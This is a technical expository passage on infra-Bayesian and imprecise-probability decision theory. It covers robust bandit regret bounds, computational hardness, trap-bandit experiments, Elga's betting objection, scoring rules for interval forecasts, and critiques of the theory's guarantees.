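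In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The timings are continuous, so there are infinitely many arms, and a small change in one light might abruptly change where people drive. Methods that assume reward varies smoothly with the arm therefore do not apply. In a simplified version, residents make a steady total number of leisure trips, but nobody can predict how many will be to the beach and how many to the cinema. The hypothesis fixes the expected total and lets the adversary choose the split. In the worst case, everyone drives to the destination with the slower lights, so the city gets the best guarantee by making both routes equally slow.

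A partial hypothesis is also easier to get right than a complete one when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes the *grain of truth problem*. If two players each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class, the strategy that learns well against the whole class may lie outside it, in which case at least one player's assumption is false.

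The agent's guarantee can also be higher than the value guaranteed by the most cautious hypothesis. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret for all of them gets at least close to the highest value that any true one guarantees. If machine A always used the 2/3 coin, and the class included the hypothesis that it does, the benchmark would be 2/3.

### Learning what the adversary can do

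Kosoy and Pathak study a case in which arms and outcomes are points in balls, and reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations for the expected outcome. With a single number x as the arm and two numbers as the outcome, an equation might be

y₁ + y₂ = 0.6 + 0.2x.

This fixes the expected sum of the two coordinates and lets the adversary choose their difference. The points (1, x, y₁, y₂) that satisfy the equation lie in a linear subspace, so learning the hypothesis means learning the subspace. The agent may never learn all of it, but it doesn't need to learn directions that the adversary never uses.

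If the agent could see expected outcomes exactly, each new one would reveal a new direction of the subspace. It sees only noisy outcomes, so Kosoy and Pathak have it keep an ellipsoid of points that it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball around zero. The agent works in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each arm x, find the mean outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no such outcome, choose that arm. Otherwise, choose the arm whose worst reward over its listed outcomes is highest.
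3. Play the chosen arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it. If not, leave the ellipsoid alone.

The rule is optimistic, even though it is based on worst cases, because the ellipsoid contains little beyond what the data have shown to be possible. The adversary therefore seems to have fewer options than it really has. The agent loses almost nothing if the arm does as well as its score, and it learns something if the arm does worse, because the average then falls outside the ellipsoid.

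The regret bound follows from counting the two kinds of block:

- An enlargement more than doubles the square of the ellipsoid's volume, which can grow only by a limited factor overall. There are therefore at most about log n enlargements, and each of these blocks costs at most a multiple of n.
- In the other blocks, the average lies inside the ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid stays within about 1/√n of the true subspace. These blocks cost about 1/√n per round, or T/√n in total.

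Ignoring logarithms, the sum n + T/√n is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), and the regret is then also about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, each block should be about 10,000 rounds long.

A fixed block length is wasteful, because a very surprising average shows up long before the block ends. The improved algorithm stops a block as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough. It also replaces the sharp boundary with a penalty, so that an arm's score is the minimum over all outcomes y of

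r(x, y) + λp(x, y),

where p measures how badly y fits the ellipsoid. A block of length n now costs about λ + n/λ. There are only about log T blocks, so the total is about λ log T + T/λ, and λ = √T gives regret of about √T. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the authors' notes.

No algorithm can guarantee regret better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. This is because the problem reduces to an ordinary linear bandit when the equations allow only one mean outcome for each arm, and √T is a known lower bound for linear bandits.

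The constants are large, however. Even with one-dimensional arms and outcomes, the explicit bound exceeds the largest possible regret for more than the first ten billion rounds. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for shorter runs, though the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

The bound also gets worse when the solutions of the equations barely touch the ball of outcomes. For example, a line tangent to a disc of radius 1 meets it at a single point, but moving the line inwards by 0.01 makes them overlap along a chord of length 0.28. A tiny error in the hypothesis can therefore greatly change what the adversary can do.

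Hypotheses made of inequalities, such as "this arm yields at least 0.7", can be much harder to learn than those made of equations. An inequality can hold when the true value is far from the bound, and then the outcomes do not show where the bound is. Kosoy gives a family of D-dimensional problems that approach this case. Their regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 for D = 21.

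### Small changes that make the problem intractable

The √T algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The hard step is choosing the arm, because the agent has to maximise a minimum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum. This turns the step into a quadratic problem with a fixed number of constraints, which a known algorithm can solve.

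Several slightly more general problems are *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for a large family of problems that most researchers believe have none.

| Change to the problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Arms form a simplex (all mixtures of a few basic arms) | Still easy: run Exp3 on the basic arms |
| Arms form a polytope, such as a cube | NP-hard |
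| Outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| The coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm | NP-hard |

The cube shows how such a problem can hide inside a bandit. Take a network with n points, and let an arm assign each point i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. For each link between points i and j, the hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the expected outcome at γ(xᵢ − xⱼ), where γ is a small constant. The reward is one further coordinate, which the adversary can push down until the expected outcome reaches the edge of the ball. The worst-case reward is therefore

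−√(1 − γ² Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²),

with the sum taken over all links. The best arm makes the sum as large as possible, and some arm that uses only the numbers −1 and 1 achieves this. Each link between a −1 and a 1 then adds 4 to the sum. Choosing the best arm thus amounts to splitting the network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, a well-known NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT.

The result for outcomes causes the most difficulty in practice, because the distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. These results concern how computing time grows with problem size, so a problem with few outcomes may still be easy.

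In the cube example, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Learning can also be hard when finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy. Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which every hypothesis corresponds to a group of k points in a network, and the best arm is the one that names that group. The adversary shows the agent the same network in every round, and these observations are consistent with any group whose points are all linked to one another. An agent with low regret would have to find such a group, which is also NP-hard.

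### Decisions with several steps

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to any set of hypotheses that assign a credal set to each action. One of its examples is a household robot that can describe its own movements with ordinary probabilities but people's behaviour only with a credal set.

Their method separates forecasting from choosing. The forecasts come from a simulated betting market in which each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts lie far outside its credal sets. As in defensive forecasting, the market sets its forecasts so that the bettors as a group cannot gain. With 100 hypotheses, this keeps the forecasts' total error relative to the true hypothesis below 10 with probability 99%, however many rounds there are. The total error is the sum of expected squared Hellinger distances,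 each between 0 and 1.

A forecast can be accurate in this sense and still overestimate the agent's reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the arm always gives 0.8, and the forecast is always 0.9. The forecast never contradicts the hypothesis, but it is 0.1 too high every time. The market therefore includes a pessimist, a trader that makes money whenever rewards fall short of the forecasts.

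To choose an action, the agent looks for a random mix of actions that tests any hypothesis under which it could earn much more than the mix is expected to earn. The outcomes should show whether that hypothesis is true. The *decision-estimation coefficient* measures how well the best mix can do this. Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows more slowly than T if suitable forecasts exist and the coefficient shrinks quickly enough as the forecasts improve. If the coefficient shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can keep regret below T raised to any fixed power less than 1.

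An action in this theory can be a policy for a whole episode, which allows hypotheses about environments with memory. A *robust Markov decision process* has a set of states, and for each state and action it gives a credal set for the reward and the next state. If V_k(s) is the best total the agent can guarantee from state s with k steps left, then

V_k(s) = max over a of min over p in M(s, a) of E_p[r + V_{k−1}(s′)],

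where M(s, a) is the credal set and s′ is the next state. This is the backward calculation for imprecise Markov chains with a choice of action added.

In the game of cooperation, the state can be the agent's own previous move. Suppose the hypothesis is that the opponent cooperates with probability at least 0.9 after the agent cooperates, and may do anything after the agent defects.

| Rounds left | Guaranteed total after cooperating | Guaranteed total after defecting |
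|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 (defect) | 1.0 (defect) |
| 2 | 7.3 (cooperate) | 4.6 (cooperate) |
| 3 | 10.0 (cooperate) | 7.3 (cooperate) |

In a ten-round game that starts as if the agent had just cooperated, the best policy is to cooperate until the last round. This guarantees an expected total reward of 28.9, compared with 13.6 for always defecting. Minimizing regret against the best fixed action led the agent to defect, but with a partial hypothesis about how the opponent responds, it can guarantee itself most of the benefit of cooperating.

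When the agent has to learn the credal sets over T episodes, each with H steps, S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of about H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The bound assumes rewards are scaled so that expected totals of at most 1 are possible. An earlier algorithm's bound grew as T^(2/3). For H = 10 and S = A = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 160,000 episodes for the new algorithm and about 4 million for the old one. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T. For comparison, they cite a family of these problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

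Most other work on robust Markov decision processes considers an agent that trains in a simulator and then has to cope with a real environment that differs from it by a limited amount. The credal sets are balls centred on the simulator's probabilities, and the training data follow those central probabilities. This suits an agent with a good simulator, while Appel and Kosoy's approach suits one that has to learn in the real environment, where the adversary's choices already affect the data.

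### What must still be true

All these robust guarantees assume that some hypothesis in the class is true as a partial description, which means that its credal sets contain the actual chances in every round. If no hypothesis in the class meets this condition, V\* is undefined and the theorems do not apply.

Suppose machine B pays with probability 0.4 for a million flips and then never pays again, so the hypothesis that its chance is constant is false. An agent that relies on B's overall average will keep playing B until that average falls below 1/3, which takes about 200,000 more flips. It earns nothing during those flips, while A would have paid at least 1/3 per flip on average.

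An agent can have low regret and still do almost anything after a record that all its hypotheses make extremely improbable. For example, an agent whose hypotheses all give each machine a constant chance of paying could start with the worst machine and stay there for as long as wins and losses strictly alternate. If they always alternate, the agent never leaves. Under any constant chance, however, this policy wastes at most three plays on average, so the agent can still have low regret for every hypothesis.

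Adding weaker hypotheses makes it more likely that one is true, but weaker hypotheses guarantee less reward. The hypothesis "A pays with probability at least 1/3, and B may do anything" remains true when B breaks, and its value is 1/3. Yet the agent that wasted 200,000 flips still meets this guarantee, because it earned 400,000 in 1.2 million flips, exactly 1/3 per flip. Regret counts rewards from the start, so an agent that has done better than its benchmark can lose its whole surplus before the guarantee protects it.

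The theorems also require mistakes to be reversible. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to 0 forever. Under one hypothesis the good door is on the left, and under another it is on the right. If the agent goes left with probability q, its regret over T rounds is (1 − q)T under the first hypothesis and qT under the second, so at least one of these regrets is T/2 or more. A single hypothesis that lets the adversary decide what lies behind the chosen door would remove the regret, but only because the guaranteed reward would then be 0 whichever door the agent chose.

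Robust bandits avoid such traps because every round offers the same arms with the same credal sets. The adversary can remember a mistake and punish it, but V\* already accounts for the worst it can do. Episodic problems avoid traps because each episode begins from the same starting state. A theorem about an agent with one continuous life needs some other assumption that rules out permanent damage, such as that the agent can get from any state to any other.

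## When does imprecision pay, and what does it cost?

Imprecision helps when a mistake would do serious harm and the agent can discover that its prior was wrong only by making that mistake. In experiments from 2026, an agent that guarded against its worst case avoided disasters that an agent with a badly chosen prior ran into. When there was no danger, the cautious agent missed more than half of the available reward. The experiments did not measure other drawbacks of imprecision, such as harder calculations and the lack of a good way to score imprecise forecasts.

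### An interval and a trap

Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems in which every round offers the same choices. As a check, they gave it a single distribution, and it made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

The next test was a bandit whose arms each give a reward of 1 with some probability, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The probabilities can change at every step, and the agent does not know what controls them. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always plays the second arm. Its regret is at most 0.3 per step, while an agent that always plays the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per step.

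Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one corner of the allowed range, and some corners favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second arm. The test therefore shows that an imprecise agent can do without a prior here, but not that it does better than a Bayesian agent with a sensible prior.

Their trap bandit is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers each arm equally likely to be the better one, but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents do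 assign one, and the greedy ones among them always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% on "risky" | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% on "risky" | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
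| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% on "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true, hardly helped when the prior was wrong. The median regret was still 595.2.

These figures are consistent with runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. If those were the settings, an agent that has learned which arm gives a reward more often, and assigns probability α to a risky world, values that arm at 0.7 − 10α and the other at 0.3. A greedy Bayesian then avoids the trapped arm whenever α is above 0.04. A 5% prior on a risky world would have made it cautious too, even though the true share of risky worlds was 99%.

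With a prior of 1%, the agent keeps pulling the trapped arm, and each pull without a catastrophe makes it slightly more confident that the world is safe, until the catastrophe corrects it. If the agent were only forecasting, giving the truth a weight of 1% would lose it at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but because it has to act, it loses 1,000 before it learns the same thing. This is why a Bayesian agent with a switching prior can do so well at forecasting the two-coin sequence, where no single error is ruinous, while a similar error in the prior can be disastrous here.

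In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent plays the worse arm almost every time and earns an average reward of about 0.3 per step, when it could have earned 0.7. On these figures, its caution leads to lower average regret than the 1% prior does once more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

A test this small can show only that worst-case choice works as intended when the danger is among the agent's hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues call the 1% prior misspecified, but every agent's hypotheses included the true world, so the problem was realizable. The experiment did not test how the agents would handle a danger that none of their hypotheses included, which is the case infra-Bayesianism was designed for.

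Another of their tests, Newcomb's problem, involves no imprecision. A predictor guesses whether the agent will take only the first box or both. The second box always holds 1, and the predictor puts 10 in the first only if it expects the agent to leave the second. The agent, which knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy exactly, correctly took only the first box whenever that accuracy was above 55%. It succeeded because its model let the prediction depend on its own policy.

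### Refusing a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that imprecise beliefs have no acceptable connection to action. Suppose an agent's probability of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers it two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A loses 10 if it rains and wins 15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it does not.

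An agent that takes both bets gains 5 whatever the weather. Elga assumes that a rational agent that knows about both offers in advance will accept at least one. An agent with an exact probability always does, because Bet A is attractive at probabilities below 0.6 and Bet B at probabilities above 0.4. But E-admissibility and maximality make each bet optional when considered alone, so they allow the agent to refuse both.

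Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. The agent could price every bet at the midpoint of its range, here 0.45, but it would then have the exact prices that the range was meant to avoid. (Midpoints can even be incoherent. In the football example, the midpoints for a win, a draw and a defeat are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.175, so an agent that bought all three tickets at those prices would pay 1.175 for a certain return of 1.) A second repair is for the agent to narrow its range to between 0.6 and 0.8 after refusing Bet A, so that it then wants Bet B. That would be like becoming more confident of rain because you had put on a raincoat. A third repair requires the agent to plan ahead or to avoid bad sequences of choices. Elga objects that the agent's attitude to Bet B would then have to depend on whether it had already refused Bet A, although the money at stake is the same.

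Maximin survives the argument if the agent looks ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the calculation for the second choice:

| Choice on Bet A | Worst expected total if it accepts Bet B | Worst expected total if it refuses Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | −5 |
| Refused | −7.5 | 0 |

The agent can work out in advance that it will accept Bet B if it has accepted Bet A and refuse it otherwise. It is then choosing between both bets, worth 5, and neither, worth 0, so it accepts both. Elga concedes this point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Bradley and Steele, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), also defend imprecise beliefs against Elga. Looking ahead does not help an agent that follows a permissive rule, because the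 rule leaves open what the agent will do when Bet B arrives.

Mahtani replies that people with imprecise beliefs bet unpredictably, so they cannot rely on their own later choices. This is a serious problem for people, whose probability ranges are vague and whose moods change, but a much smaller one for a program that stores its credal set and always applies maximin, because it can calculate what it will do.

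Elga's argument therefore limits how an agent can use imprecise beliefs but does not rule them out. The agent has to keep track of the bets it already holds and anticipate future ones. Even then, as Elga notes in the errata, maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. One example is the agent that would pay up to 0.5 to keep the referee quiet about the hidden coin.

### No honest score for an interval

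A *scoring rule* gives a forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if forecasters always expect a lower penalty from announcing what they believe than from announcing anything else. Squared error is strictly proper for exact forecasts. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule whose penalty is a single number is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts.

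Suppose a scoring rule penalizes exact forecasts by their squared error, and penalizes the interval from 1/3 to 2/3 by u after heads and v after tails.

1. If √u + √v is less than 1, some exact forecast has a higher penalty than the interval on both outcomes. A forecaster who believes that exact forecast does better to announce the interval.
2. If √u + √v is at least 1, some exact forecast does at least as well as the interval on both outcomes. Nobody then has a reason to announce the interval.

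For example, if the interval's penalty is 0.20 whether the coin lands heads or tails, a forecaster who is sure that the coin is fair will announce the interval to avoid the 0.25 penalty for announcing 1/2. If the interval's penalty is 0.30, a forecaster with imprecise beliefs will announce 1/2.

One way to avoid this problem is to ask for each end of the range separately. Suppose the forecaster names a buying price b for a heads ticket. A price between 0 and 1 is then drawn at random, and the forecaster must buy a ticket at that price if it is below b. If the chance of heads is p, the expected gain is bp − b²/2. For a forecaster who uses maximin with the range from 1/3 to 2/3, the worst case is p = 1/3, so the best choice of b is 1/3. Asking for a selling price in a similar way gives the upper end, 2/3.

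But the method fails if the forecaster adds the two gains. Honest answers guarantee a total of 2/9, while naming 1/2 for both prices guarantees 1/4 because the risks cancel. The forecaster hides its imprecision for the same reason that the agent in Elga's example accepts both bets. Seidenfeld and colleagues' own solution is a lexicographic score, which compares forecasts by one criterion and uses another only to break ties.

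Fröhlich and Williamson argue that scores for imprecise forecasts should depend on a model of how the data arise. They consider imprecise beliefs justified if the data come from a set of probabilities, but their argument does not extend to an agent that merely doesn't know the value of one fixed chance. For now, the lack of a strictly proper score is a practical handicap, because forecasters are usually trained to minimise a single number, and no such number rewards honest reports of imprecision.

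### Harder calculations

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables in which each variable has a probability distribution for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. A *credal network* replaces each distribution with a credal set. Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no variables, of which 18 each depend on two others. The Bayesian version contains 74 probabilities. If each becomes an interval, the highest and lowest answers to a question about the network lie among the 2⁷⁴ (about 2 × 10²²) combinations of interval endpoints.

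Good algorithms can skip most of the combinations, but not always. Exact calculation is NP-hard in general for both Bayesian and credal networks. In a Bayesian tree, where each variable depends directly on at most one other, the work grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But Denis Mauá and colleagues proved in 2014 that exact calculation in credal trees can be NP-hard even when one variable has three possible values and the rest have two.

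The difficulty comes from *strong independence*, the requirement that every extreme point of the credal set be an ordinary Bayesian network. The calculation must then use the same choice of endpoints throughout. A weaker condition, *epistemic irrelevance*, requires only that a variable's bounds, given the variables that directly influence it, stay the same when the agent learns about other variables that do not depend on it. Credal trees are then tractable because the calculation can proceed one variable at a time, as it does for imprecise Markov chains. The weaker condition also seems better suited to an environment in which the probabilities keep changing, so an agent there may avoid the worst of the difficulty.

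Choosing actions can also be computationally hard, since several natural versions of the robust bandit problem are NP-hard. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent only with a few hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes, leaving larger hypothesis classes and continuous states for future work.

### Ignoring good news

In the bandit with two intervals, suppose the first arm gives a reward 70% of the time for a million steps, while the second does so 40% of the time. The infra-Bayesian agent stays on the second arm throughout and misses about 300,000 rewards. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour by arguing that an adversary could be producing the first arm's good results to lure the agent into switching.

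That defence is convincing for a single choice but not for a million. Over that many, Exp3 would average close to 0.7 if the first arm is good, and at worst slightly below 0.4 if it is bait. An agent that can tolerate the losses from exploring can therefore guard against the worst case without ignoring its experience.

In the trap bandit, Exp3 keeps trying both arms, and a single unlucky pull loses more than the agent could earn in a thousand safe ones. The case for strict caution is therefore strongest when exploration is dangerous or when the agent has too few rounds to benefit from what it learns.

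An infra-Bayesian agent can also be less conservative if it starts with more hypotheses, such as one that gives the first arm a constant chance of 0.7. The set in Aryal and colleagues' test left the agent nothing to learn, so the test shows extreme conservatism that the theory permits but does not require.

### How much do infra-Bayesian guarantees promise?

Infra-Bayesianism is meant for learning problems that are not realizable, as Kosoy explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Matolcsi concludes in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) that its general guarantees for such problems are "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory.

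In an example from the discussion under the post, an agent sees either a good signal, which brings no loss, or a bad signal, which brings a loss of 1, in each round. It also chooses between an action with no loss and one with a loss of 0.1. The actions don't affect the signals, so the second action is wasteful. The agent's only hypothesis is that anything may happen, so the worst case is an endless run of bad signals. A policy of taking the wasteful action after every good signal has no regret, because no good signals arrive in the worst case and the policy does as well there as any other. If the real environment sends only good signals, the agent needlessly loses 0.1 in almost every round.

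More detailed hypotheses can prevent this, even if they are incomplete. Matolcsi's example uses square-free numbers, which are not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. They make up about 60.8% of all whole numbers. Suppose bad signals come in exactly the square-free rounds, and the agent is tempted to take the costly action for as long as it sees this pattern. Add the hypothesis that signals are always good in rounds divisible by 4 or 9, and may be anything in the others:

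1. Under this hypothesis, an adversary could send bad signals in up to 66.7% of rounds.
2. If it follows the square-free pattern instead, it gives up 0.059 per round in bad signals but makes the agent waste 0.1.
3. The pattern is therefore worse for the agent than the most frequent bad signals. The wasteful policy now has regret in every round, so an agent that learns this hypothesis cannot follow it.

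A classical agent whose hypotheses are all models with finitely many hidden states lacks this protection, because each model makes a long stretch of the exact pattern extremely improbable. But the infra-Bayesian hypothesis must be detailed enough. If it covered only multiples of 4, the adversary would give up 0.142 per round to gain 0.1, and the wasteful policy would pass.

Matolcsi illustrates the problem with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. If enough unexplained good things happen, none of the agent's hypotheses can account for them as the work of an adversary, and its guarantee no longer stops it from touching the stove. A defender of the theory replied in the comments that every learning agent has to explore. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already explored, and that sunny weather should not undo what it knows about stoves. The defender then argued that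 a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it, but could not find a satisfactory formal condition that guarantees this. Such an algorithm makes the behaviour less likely in practice, but the theorems still do not rule it out.

A proposed remedy is to add hypotheses that limit how bad unexplained events can be on average, but this is difficult when frequencies never settle. A hypothesis such as "at least ten good signals in every hundred rounds" fails if good and bad signals come in ever longer runs, and so does every version with a longer fixed period. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life would have to refer to the length of that life, which the definition of learnability does not allow. The problem is milder for the two-coin sequence, because the chance of heads is at least 1/3 on every flip and a hypothesis can include that bound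 without specifying a period.

The classical alternative is also stronger in one respect than the motivation for infra-Bayesianism suggests. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that if all the even-numbered bits of a sequence are the same, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts them with near certainty, whatever pattern the other bits follow, even an uncomputable one. The result does not cover sequences where those bits are only usually the same, and no program can run Solomonoff induction exactly.

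The approach therefore depends on finding a class of partial hypotheses rich enough to describe the world and small enough to compute with. Matolcsi doubts that theory can settle what is realistic here, and explains why in a companion post, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. The defender expects such a class to exist, partly because deep learning shows that simple algorithms can succeed in many different domains. That success is suggestive, but it does not establish a worst-case guarantee in any of those domains.

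Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds, which came after this exchange, strengthen what the agent can guarantee when one of its partial hypotheses is true, but they do not supply the hypotheses. *New paper infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, which announced the bounds, describes them as "not quite as tight" as their classical counterparts.

Another criticism is that infra-Bayesianism limits what an agent can value. In an extension of the theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can act only as if no event had negative value, so it could not treat the creation of a suffering person as bad in itself. This restriction is called the monotonicity principle. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the principle also follows from infra-Bayesianism itself under some reasonable extra assumptions, and that this is a significant flaw.

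### How wide should the set be?

An agent that gives up a single prior still has to choose a set of priors, and its behaviour can depend just as heavily on that choice. For example, the Bayesian agent in the trap bandit gave the risky world a probability of 1%. If we replace its prior with a linear-vacuous set, which mixes a share ε of any other distribution into that prior, the highest probability of a risky world is 0.01 + 0.99ε. The agent's evidence does not favour either of the widths ε = 0.02 and ε = 0.04, but the agent plays the dangerous arm at 0.02, where the highest probability is about 0.03, and avoids it at 0.04, where the highest probability is about 0.05.

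A wider set also does not always make the agent more careful. If the set included worlds in which both arms are trapped, the worst case would be −9.3 per pull for the arm that gives a reward more often and −9.7 for the other. Maximin would choose the first arm, which is the trapped one in every risky world of the experiment. The infra-Bayesian agent did well because its set ruled out a trap on the other arm.

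The usual complaint about exact probabilities also applies to the ends of an interval. Mahtani asks what could make someone's probability of rain on a distant date 0.424 and not 0.425. It is equally hard to say what could make the upper end of a range 0.80 and not 0.81. An agent that has to calculate a minimum needs definite ends, so it can't use the suggestion, mentioned by Elga, that the ends themselves might be vague.

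An agent that is unsure where to put the ends of an interval can move them outwards, and its lower prevision for any gamble remains a valid guarantee, though a smaller one. An exact probability can't be adjusted safely in this way, because raising it makes some bets look too good and lowering it makes the opposite bets look too good. This favours making intervals too wide rather than too narrow when the agent needs a guarantee, but not when it needs a good average result.

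Data can show, through a Sceptic's winnings, that an interval is too narrow, but never that it is too wide. The agent therefore has to decide how much reward to give up for protection against possibilities that its data have not yet shown, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.
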